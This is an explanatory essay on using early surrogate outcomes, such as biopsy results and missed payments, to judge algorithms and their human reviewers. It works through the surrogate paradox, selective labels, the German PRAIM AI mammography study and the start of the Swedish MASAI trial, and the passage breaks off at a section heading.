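# Early surrogate outcomes for judging automated decisions and their human review

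## What a surrogate outcome is and how to tell whether it can be trusted

Hospitals, lenders and courts use algorithms to estimate risk. Screening software flags suspicious mammograms, a credit score ranks loan applicants by their chance of default, and a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a new crime. In many of these settings, a person reviews the algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Whether the algorithm decided well and whether the reviewer prevented errors both depend on the final outcome, meaning the result that matters, such as death from cancer, loss on a loan or a new crime.

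Final outcomes can take years to appear. In trials of women with early HER2-positive breast cancer, whose tumours carry an excess of a growth-promoting protein, it took about 156 months (thirteen years) for 20% of the patients to die, even though all of them had already been diagnosed at the start (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A borrower can default at any point in a thirty-year mortgage. A person on parole may commit a burglary after two years without trouble, and the police may need months more to make an arrest, if they make one at all. If a hospital waited thirteen years to learn whether its radiologists improve on its software, it would probably have replaced the software by then.

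Evaluators therefore use a surrogate outcome, an earlier, measurable result that stands in for the final one. Examples are biopsy results, tumour size, missed loan payments and missed probation appointments. Using a surrogate can save a lot of time. In the same breast cancer trials, 20% of the patients had either relapsed or died after about 72 months, less than half the time it took for deaths alone to reach 20%.

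The idea of a surrogate outcome comes from medicine, and most of the theory was developed for drug trials that involved no algorithm. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate as a substitute for directly measuring whether patients live longer, feel better or function better, which researchers expect to predict benefit or harm. Between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and how strictly the definition is applied. Economists also use surrogates. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) mentions a Californian job-training programme whose evaluators used short-term employment and earnings to estimate its long-term effects.

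### Errors prevented by review

The quantity that a review programme needs to know is a difference between two counts:

errors prevented by review = bad final outcomes under the algorithm alone − bad final outcomes under the algorithm plus human review

Errors that reviewers introduce are subtracted from the errors they prevent. Suppose a reviewer overrides the algorithm 200 times. In 60 cases the override prevents a bad outcome, in 25 it causes one that the algorithm would have avoided, and in the other 115 it makes no difference. Review has prevented a net 35 errors. Counting only the successful overrides would give 60, and counting all overrides would give 200.

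Whether the reviewer improved on the algorithm is a separate question from whether the algorithm was right. The algorithm can be checked by comparing its recommendations with what happened, but judging the reviewer requires comparing what happened with review to what would have happened without it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a survey of risk assessment in criminal courts, points out that a tool can predict well and still fail to improve decisions, for instance because judges disregard it. The tools that American courts use before trial have some predictive power. Given one randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, they score the first higher about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

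In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether a risk assessment improved a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the assessment for a random subset of cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores defendants on age and criminal history, and its scores lead to a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 24% when the judge had. The judge's error rate did not change. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. The study counts such needless bail as an error, so its measure is broader than a count of new crimes.

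### Why predicting one case is not enough

A surrogate can be informative in two senses. Its individual-level association is how well it predicts the final outcome for one person or one loan. Its trial-level association is how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts the intervention's effect on the final outcome, across many trials. A lender who knows that borrowers with missed early payments tend to default later has evidence of individual-level association. To judge loan reviewers by missed early payments, the lender needs evidence of trial-level association, namely that changes in review that reduce missed payments also reduce losses.

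In breast cancer, one early outcome predicts how individual patients will do but is a poor guide to how well a treatment prevents relapse and death. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and the surgeon then removes the tissue where the tumour was. If the pathologist finds no invasive cancer left in it, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response went on to relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, though, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (a trial-level R² of 0.03, where 1 would mean that one effect fully predicts the other).

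Critics have fairly objected that twelve trials are few, that the patients had different kinds of tumour and that the trials compared very different treatments. The upper end of the confidence interval for the trial-level R² of 0.03 is 0.25. Buyse and colleagues rightly reject the further argument that the strong individual-level association is enough by itself, because a better set of trials might raise the trial-level R², but individual-level data cannot replace it. Lung cancer looks similar. The meta-analysis *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* puts the trial-level R² for survival at 0.103 across 12 trials, although response rates differed by at most ten percentage points between the treatments in each trial, which left little variation from which to estimate the association.

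The gap can arise in three ways. First, something else may affect both the surrogate and the final outcome. A patient with a slow-growing tumour tends to do well on both the surrogate and survival, and a borrower with a secure job tends to make both early and late payments. A reviewer who phones new borrowers to remind them of their first instalments will improve the early record but won't make their jobs more secure, so later payments may not improve. Second, an intervention can affect the final outcome without acting through the surrogate, as when a drug shrinks tumours but has a lethal side effect years later. Third, people act on the surrogate once they see it. Doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to women without a complete response. If that treatment works, patients on a drug with fewer complete responses may end up with the same survival as patients on the other drug. Buyse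 and colleagues consider this third mechanism arguably the most important. It can remove the trial-level association even when the surrogate is on the causal path.

Some surrogates pass, such as survival without relapse in HER2-positive breast cancer. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 in individual women, and its trial-level R² was 0.85. A surrogate that passes may later fail. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed had a trial-level R² of 0.98 in ten early trials but 0.46 in a later set of 22. Patients in the earlier trials had few effective treatments left after progression, but those in the later trials had more.

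Bodies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for rank the evidence for a surrogate outcome. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, biological plausibility is the weakest grade, individual-level association is stronger, and trial-level association is the strongest. Human review of algorithms rarely has trial-level evidence, which would require several trials that add or change review and measure both the surrogate and the final outcome. In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County experiment as the first field randomized trial of how risk assessments affect judges' decisions, and one trial is not enough to estimate a trial-level association.

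### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that researchers can examine within a single trial: given the surrogate, the final outcome does not depend on the intervention. Write R = 1 for cases with review and R = 0 for cases without, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. The criterion, which *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states with a treatment in place of review, is then

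Y ⊥ R | S

or, for every value s of the surrogate,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = 0).

For a missed payment in the first year to be a reliable surrogate for eventual loss, the share of loans with a missed payment that end in loss must be the same whether or not an officer reviewed the application. The same must hold among loans with a clean first year. If reviewed loans in that group end in loss more often than unreviewed ones, review affects losses in a way that the surrogate does not capture.

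Where the criterion holds, evaluators can use old cases to estimate the chance of a bad outcome at each value of the surrogate, and then need only the surrogate for new cases. But the criterion fails more easily than it seems it should. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can fail even when the intervention works entirely through the surrogate. The paper's example is a streaming service, where people with plenty of free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Suppose a new feature raises viewing. Among users who watch ten hours a week, those with the feature will on average have less free time than those without it, so they will cancel more often. The outcome depends on the feature even after accounting for viewing, because viewing and cancellation share an unrecorded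 cause. Adding more early measures makes the criterion more plausible, which is the reasoning behind the surrogate index, a weighted combination of several early results, but a hidden common cause can still make the criterion fail.

The criterion is also hard to use in practice because checking it requires final outcomes for both reviewed and unreviewed cases. An evaluator can therefore confirm it only after the wait that the surrogate was supposed to avoid. Buyse and colleagues judge that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but have not led to convincing claims that any particular surrogate is valid.

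### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a change improves the surrogate but worsens the final outcome, even though the two are positively associated. This is worse than having a weak surrogate, which would only be uninformative.

The best-known instance is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, a drug trial from the 1980s. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those who do are at higher risk of sudden death. Existing drugs could suppress the extra beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 recruits. One of three drugs reduced the extra beats in 1,727 of them, who were then randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate for everyone in the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two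 of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Prentice's criterion does not always protect against this. Statisticians have since proposed other criteria, including one that requires the treatment to affect the final outcome only through the surrogate, but *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can still occur under these. For example, the streaming service might add a feature that greatly increases viewing among subscribers who were never going to leave and slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. Average viewing would rise, but the service would lose subscribers.

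*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the danger. The first is whether the intervention might harm the final outcome directly, by a route outside the surrogate. For example, an extra reading of every scan could delay treatment for the women who most need it soon. The second is whether a common cause might explain the link between the surrogate and the final outcome. The third is whether the intervention might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate matters for the final outcome in others. Loan reviewers could eliminate missed payments among borrowers who would have caught up anyway and do nothing for those whose missed payments lead to default. An evaluator who can answer "probably not" to all three questions has some reason for confidence, though the answers are matters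 of judgement that no calculation can settle.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Everything so far assumes that we eventually learn the outcome of every case, but often we learn it only for the cases that the decision let through. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge has every defendant's criminal history but learns whether defendants reoffend only if they are released. Similarly, a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

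D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while working for a company that wanted to automate small loans. The data came from human loan officers. If an officer had made a loan that the AI would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower defaulted as predicted. But there was no repayment record for loans that the AI would have approved and the officer had refused.

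When a human reviewer makes the final decision, this makes the evidence lopsided, because an override can be checked against repayment only if it grants the loan. If a reviewer turns down a hundred applicants whom the algorithm would have accepted, there is no record to show how many defaults that prevented, if any.

In Dane County, the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in 948 cases. In 162 of them, the judge released someone on a signature bond when the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the court could see how those people behaved. In another 70, the judge demanded cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond, and it is unknown how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. The judge was right in all 70 cases if everyone would have offended, and the algorithm was right in all 70 if no one would have. The difference between their error counts could therefore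 vary by 140, about 15% of the 948 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by also using cases in which the judge saw no recommendation, but they cannot reduce it to a single number.

Their comparison of the judge with and without the recommendation does not have this problem, because random assignment makes the two groups alike. Both contain about the same number of people who would offend if released on a signature. In each group, the number whom the judge correctly held to cash bail is this unknown total minus the number who were free on a signature and did offend, which the court can count. The unknown total therefore cancels when one takes the difference between the groups. The experiment had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so it can give only a range for the errors prevented by review, the comparison at issue here.

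Without an experiment, researchers have to infer the missing outcomes from other cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of New York bail decisions that relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe what those people do after release. A study of sentencing in Virginia used a cruder method, assuming that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score. That works only if judges jail people for reasons already reflected in the score, but judges also respond to things that aren't recorded in the data.

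The decision can also determine whether a surrogate is observed. A woman whom the clinic never calls back has no biopsy, and a loan the lender never made cannot default early. Ji and colleagues note that missing surrogates violate the usual assumptions about surrogacy even when the final outcomes are missing purely at random.

### From fewer flags to fewer errors

Now suppose that none of this applies and every case has a surrogate result. A programme randomly divides 20,000 cases into two groups of 10,000. In the group without review, 500 cases end badly, compared with 400 in the group with review, so review prevents 100 errors. The surrogate flags 60% of the bad cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so its specificity, the share of good cases it leaves unflagged, is 95%.

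Without review: 0.60 × 500 + 0.05 × 9,500 = 300 + 475 = 775 flags

With review: 0.60 × 400 + 0.05 × 9,600 = 240 + 480 = 720 flags

The surrogate shows a difference of 55, a little over half the true difference. It understates the relative effect even more, because most flags in both groups are false alarms that review does not affect. Flags fall by 7%, while bad outcomes fall by 20%.

One can undo the dilution. If the error rates are the same in both groups, then, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) sets out for safety models in drug discovery,

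apparent rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).

The last term is identical in the two groups and drops out when one subtracts them, which leaves

errors prevented = difference in flags ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 55 ÷ 0.55 = 100.

The division also magnifies random error. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval around the 100 would run from about −33 to 233, even if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. Counting final outcomes directly would give an interval of 43 to 157. A programme that relies on this surrogate would need more than five times as many cases to reach the same precision, and collecting them would use up some of the time the surrogate saved.

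More cases will fix a lack of precision. The bigger problem is that the correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without review, and review could change them. The surrogate will pick up a larger share of bad cases if reviewers order more tests, and a smaller share if they learn to target the surrogate. The table keeps the 775 flags without review and the divisor of 0.55, and changes only what happens with review.

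| Bad outcomes with review | Sensitivity with review | Flags with review | Errors prevented, by the formula | Errors prevented, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 720 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 50% | 725 | 91 | 0 |
| 520 | 50% | 734 | 75 | −20 |
| 400 | 75% | 780 | −9 | 100 |

A ten-point drop in the surrogate's sensitivity makes useless review look almost as good as effective review. In the third row, review causes 20 bad outcomes, but the formula gives an estimate of 75 prevented, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. In the last row, effective review looks slightly harmful because it made the surrogate more sensitive.

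The same problem occurs in other fields. In simulations of vaccine studies, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows that a difference of five percentage points in a test's sensitivity between vaccinated and unvaccinated people biases the estimated effect. The direction of the bias depends on which group has the higher sensitivity. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the formula in cases where one language model grades the answers of two others. On a set of biology questions, the grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed the grader was equally accurate for both models then ranked the better model as the worse one, and the result appeared certain.

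The formula's assumption is easily confused with Prentice's criterion, which requires that flagged cases turn out badly equally often with and without review. In the example, 300 of 775 flagged cases end badly without review (39%) and 240 of 720 with it (33%), so the criterion is not met. An evaluator who relied on it anyway would apply the unreviewed group's rates, 39% for flagged cases and 2% for unflagged ones, to the reviewed group. They would predict about 480 bad outcomes and conclude that review had prevented 20 errors instead of 100. The formula treats the surrogate as an imperfect test for a bad outcome, whereas Prentice's criterion treats it as a step on the way to one. When every combination of flag and outcome occurs, both assumptions can hold only if review changes neither the surrogate nor the final outcome. The evaluator therefore has to decide which description fits before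 interpreting the drop of 55 flags.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from cases whose final outcomes are already known, and those cases will often predate the review programme. Fiedler advises estimating them separately for each thing being compared before assuming that they match. For a review programme, this means following some reviewed and some unreviewed cases to their final outcomes. Manyara and colleagues urge trial teams to consider collecting final outcomes even when a trial is too small to detect an effect on them, because nobody can validate the surrogate later without them.

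## Biopsy results: AI-supported mammography in Germany

In cancer screening, a biopsy is the quickest check on a decision. A doctor takes a small sample of the suspicious tissue and a pathologist looks for cancer cells in it, usually within weeks of the mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used biopsy results as a surrogate outcome to judge AI support in the German screening programme. Their study, PRAIM, covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company, as did some of the study's authors.

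### From mammogram to biopsy

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read the images independently. If neither finds anything suspicious, screening ends until the next invitation. If either does, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. Recalled women have more imaging, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, and usually have a biopsy only if the finding still looks suspicious. In PRAIM, the images of 54,337 women went to a consensus conference, 19,330 women were recalled, 4,824 had a biopsy and 2,881 had cancer. About 99% of the women in the study did not have a biopsy, the test that serves as the surrogate.

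In PRAIM, 14.9% of recalls ended in a cancer diagnosis (the positive predictive value of recall), as did 59.6% of biopsies (the positive predictive value of biopsy).

At the reading stage, Vara's software puts a "normal" tag on the examinations it scores as least suspicious, about 57% of the total. Radiologists see the tag in their worklist before they open the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software shows an alert called the "safety net", but only after a radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist must either accept it, which changes the reading to suspicious, or reject it. The remaining 42% or so get neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists cannot simply copy the alert when they first judge an examination, because it appears afterwards, but they could copy the normal tag.

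### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was not a randomized trial. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer, and in 152,970 of the group's 260,739 examinations only one did. Radiologists chose which software to use case by case, often after seeing the tag. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their older software for the rest, partly because it could zoom all four images at once. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group, so the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms.

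Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The adjustment matters a great deal:

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
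|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Positive predictive value of biopsy | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

On three of the four measures, the AI group looks worse before the adjustment and better after it. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and the researchers tested theirs by repeating the analysis with a sham intervention that could have no effect. Detection differed by 0.8%, close to the zero expected without bias. They conclude that no bias remains, which is too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test doesn't rule out a bias that is large relative to the 17.6% effect they report for the AI.

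The nearly flat recall rate may not carry over to other programmes either. In the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, recall fell by a fifth in a Danish programme that adopted AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The meta-analysis attributes such differences to where programmes set the AI's threshold and how they settle disagreements.

### What the reviews caught

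PRAIM contains two different reviews. With normal tags, radiologists check the software. With alerts, the software checks the radiologists, who then decide whether to believe it. These are the raw counts for the AI group:

| | Examinations tagged normal | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Sent to consensus, or alert accepted | 8,032 | 1,077 |
| Recalls | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers | 20 | 204 |
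| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

The AI group overall had 6.9 recalls per cancer. Overriding a normal tag was therefore a very inefficient way to find cancer, while accepting an alert was efficient. The 1,905 recalls after a normal tag led to only 82 biopsies, so further imaging cleared most of these women. Still, 20 women had cancer after the software had tagged their exams normal.

A programme run only to maximise positive predictive value would stop these recalls. That would raise the raw value for the AI group from 14.5% to 17.1%, but the 20 cancers would go undetected. The value would rise because it does not count cancers among women who are not recalled.

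Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most, but perhaps not all. According to the notes to the study's public dataset, an alert counts as accepted if at least one reader changed their mind. The other reader may already have marked the same mammogram as suspicious, in which case it would have gone to consensus without the alert. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, not far from the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

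The researchers also calculated the results if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, so human review of these examinations adds very little when judged by biopsy results. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, instead of 2.5% lower.

In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that PRAIM did not test this arrangement, since radiologists in the study could read every mammogram. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the software immediately, and says that a monitoring system will return a site to full human reading if signals such as its cancer detection or recall rate leave set limits.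 But detection rates would be a poor way to notice wrongly cleared cancers, because the 20 cancers were 1.2% of those found in the AI group, and a site's detection rate could easily vary by more than that from year to year.

### Did the normal tag make radiologists less careful?

The software also scored the control group's mammograms, but the radiologists there did not see the results. Comparing the groups therefore gives a rough check on whether seeing the tag affects how well radiologists look. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group.

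This comparison is unadjusted, and the numbers are small. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to just under 1. Radiologists may also have switched to their older software when a normal-tagged mammogram looked suspicious, which would have moved cancers into the control group.

Readers spent less time on tagged examinations, averaging 39 seconds against 67 for the others, but this would be expected if the tagged ones were easier. They were no less willing to override the tag, sending 5.2% of tagged examinations to consensus, compared with 5.1% in the control group, and recalling slightly more of them (1.2% against 1.1%). The shortfall appears only at biopsy. It does not establish that the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, but the 20 they found cannot show that their attention was unaffected.

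### The alerts that radiologists rejected

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and accepted another 536 that did not lead to recall. Most of these 1,692 alerts were probably not followed by further tests, although some women with rejected alerts may have been recalled because the other reader was suspicious. This is a medical example of the selective-labels problem, because biopsies can confirm accepted alerts but rarely show whether a rejected alert was right.

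Without those results, no one can calculate how many errors the review prevented. Rejecting an alert spares a woman an unnecessary recall if she is healthy but delays her diagnosis if she has cancer. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones (204 in 1,077), radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers. The true number is almost certainly lower, because they presumably accepted the alerts that looked worst.

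Norwegian data suggest a lower figure. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a later version of Vara's software on old mammograms that radiologists had read without it. They looked for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screen. Among the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, radiologists had found 3,795 cancers at screening. Of the remaining 6,377 or so, 147 (2.3%) were followed by an interval cancer. For the top 2%, the rate was 1.7%. At those rates, between 19 and 27 of the 1,156 rejected German alerts would be followed by an interval cancer. This estimate leaves out cancers found at the next screening round and assumes that the rejected German alerts resemble high-scoring Norwegian mammograms, which is far from certain.

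A high score before a diagnosis does not prove that the software detected the cancer. In a separate British evaluation, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 25% of later interval cancers, but only 58% of those flags were on the precise lesion. A radiologist who rejects a mark on the wrong spot has judged that spot correctly, even if the woman later develops cancer elsewhere in the breast.

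Radiologists are surely right to reject many AI alerts. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, 2026) reviewed 120 mammograms that two other AI models had scored in their top 5% but that were followed by six years with no cancer diagnosis. Around 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone, small mineral deposits that are often harmless. When the reviewers could compare the images with earlier mammograms, they judged 93% of the cases negative, compared with 58% when they could not. They knew none of the women had cancer, which will have made the judgement easier, but the gap suggests that earlier images give radiologists good grounds for rejecting some alerts.

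Radiologists also reject correct AI marks. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using 220 women whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks. The experiment used different software and a far higher proportion of cancers than is found in screening, so it can't show how often this happens in Germany. Unlike in PRAIM, however, the researchers knew whether each rejected mark was correct.

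### Cancers that nobody recalled

Biopsy results also leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. In the Norwegian data, radiologists had found 21 cancers at screening among the lowest-scoring 50% of examinations, but 342 interval cancers followed. Among the lowest-scoring 70%, there were 107 screen-detected cancers and 625 interval cancers. In PRAIM, the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, which is between these two thresholds. The 20 cancers that German radiologists found in examinations tagged normal are therefore likely to be a small part of those that would appear within two years.

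Most of the other cancers are not failures of review. Hovda and colleagues note that interval cancers with low scores were more often of aggressive types, which suggests that many grew quickly after the mammogram. Also, a cancer that would be missed with or without human review does not change the number of errors that review prevents. But if the normal tag makes radiologists less careful, the extra missed cancers would be in this group, and biopsy results would not reveal them.

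Cancer can be diagnosed late even when a woman is recalled. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports that in a Dutch screening programme without AI, nearly 5% of the women whose cancer was found through recall had it confirmed more than three months after recall. PRAIM allowed at least 200 days for results, enough to include some such delayed diagnoses but not all cancers missed at the first assessment.

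### When a real cancer makes no difference

Even a correct biopsy result provides little evidence of whether finding the cancer helped. Suppose screening finds a tumour in 2023 that the woman would have noticed herself in 2026, a lead time of three years. She benefits if treatment works better in 2023 than it would have in 2026. If she would have been cured either way, she gains little except perhaps gentler treatment. If she would have died in 2030 either way, she survives seven years after diagnosis instead of four but lives no longer.

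A cancer is overdiagnosed if it would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime, so treating it can only hurt her. The pathologist's report could be the same whether or not a cancer is overdiagnosed, and both kinds count equally toward the detection rate.

The problem is especially serious for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts. According to *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, about 20% to 40% of untreated cases spread into the surrounding tissue within ten years, becoming invasive cancer. Most women with DCIS still have surgery because doctors cannot reliably tell which cases will progress. A biopsy may not establish that the disease is confined to the ducts, since the needle can miss an invasive area nearby, according to *Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive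 DCIS*.

Trials without AI have begun to test whether some women can safely avoid surgery. The COMET trial, summarized in *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*, compared surgery with active monitoring in 957 women with lower-risk DCIS. After two years, 4.2% of the monitored women had invasive cancer in the same breast, compared with 5.9% of those assigned to surgery. The higher rate in the surgery group does not show that surgery causes cancer, because one purpose of the operation is to find invasive disease that is already there (Thorat 2025, *COMETgazing*). Two years is also a short follow-up, since the median time to progression in an earlier trial was 4.9 years among women who had no further treatment after surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that a Japanese trial of hormone treatment without surgery had an estimated five-year invasive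 cancer rate of 9.8%, above the 7% limit the trial had set.

### Two readings of the German results

After adjustment, AI support in PRAIM was associated with 17.6% more cancers found, but the increase was very uneven:

| | Control group, per 1,000 | AI group, per 1,000 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 5.7 | 6.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| DCIS | 0.8 | 1.4 | +67.6% (29.6% to 116.8%) |
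| Invasive cancers | 4.8 | 5.2 | +7.8% (−4.3% to 21.3%) |
| Invasive, grade 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +30.0% (0.7% to 67.9%) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −28.7% (−48.4% to −1.4%) |

Grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

The favourable interpretation is that AI support finds cancers earlier. If so, some of the extra DCIS would have become invasive by the next screening round, and some of the extra grade 1 tumours would have been larger. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that earlier detection may explain part of the DCIS increase. Of the 204 cancers found through the alerts, 142 were invasive and only 61 were DCIS, which gives this interpretation some support.

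On the unfavourable reading, AI support mostly adds cancers that did not need finding. The types that increased most are those most prone to overdiagnosis, while the most dangerous types made up a smaller share of the cancers found. Thorat argues that some invasive cancers are overdiagnosed too, so finding more of them may not be entirely a benefit. The alerts account for only 0.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, whereas the adjusted increase was 0.6. The two figures weight women differently, but the gap suggests that much of the extra DCIS had another source, perhaps closer reading of untagged mammograms or differences between the groups that the adjustment missed.

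The fall in grade 3 cancers cannot be a success of early detection. The study lasted less than 20 months, women are invited every two years, and each woman appears in the data once. AI support could therefore affect whether radiologists found a tumour on that day's mammogram, but not the tumour's grade. The fall must come from chance, differences between the groups, gaps in the records, or grade 3 cancers that AI-supported readers missed. Gaps in the records are a real possibility, since the grade is missing for 5.1% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 1.8% in the control group. If readers did miss some grade 3 cancers, many of those should soon have caused symptoms.

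If AI support mainly brings diagnoses forward, women screened with it should have fewer invasive cancers in later years, and if it mainly adds overdiagnosis, they should have about as many as other women. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to find out, including for women whose alerts were rejected, but this may not give a clear answer. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 3D mammography, without AI, in nearly 100,000 women in the same German programme. Screening with 3D images found a larger share of cancers. Invasive cancers in the two years after a normal result were 24% less common with 3D, but the difference was not statistically significant.

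## Cancers that appear later: a Swedish trial and a British study of arbitration

Many of the cancers that biopsy results leave out are found within a few years. Some are interval cancers, which usually cause symptoms before the next screening invitation, and others are detected at the next screening round. Both appear long before anyone can count deaths, so they provide an early check on the biopsy results.

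The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared interval cancers in screening with and without AI support. A British study followed women through the next screening round to see what happened to those in whose cases human arbitrators had overruled an AI.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to an AI group or a control group between April 2021 and December 2022. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the German study. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

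Radiologists could see the score in their worklist and next to the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of these 655 women and did not recall the other 400 or so.

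One worry in Germany was that a "normal" tag might make radiologists less careful. MASAI's designers, by contrast, wanted the score to influence radiologists. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low scores should be less ready to recall those women, which prevents false alarms, and more ready to recall women with high scores, among whom cancer is common. If a low score also leads radiologists to overlook real tumours, some of those tumours should later appear as interval cancers.

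Neither group had the AI working alone, so the trial cannot count the errors prevented by review.

### More cancers at screening, slightly fewer afterwards

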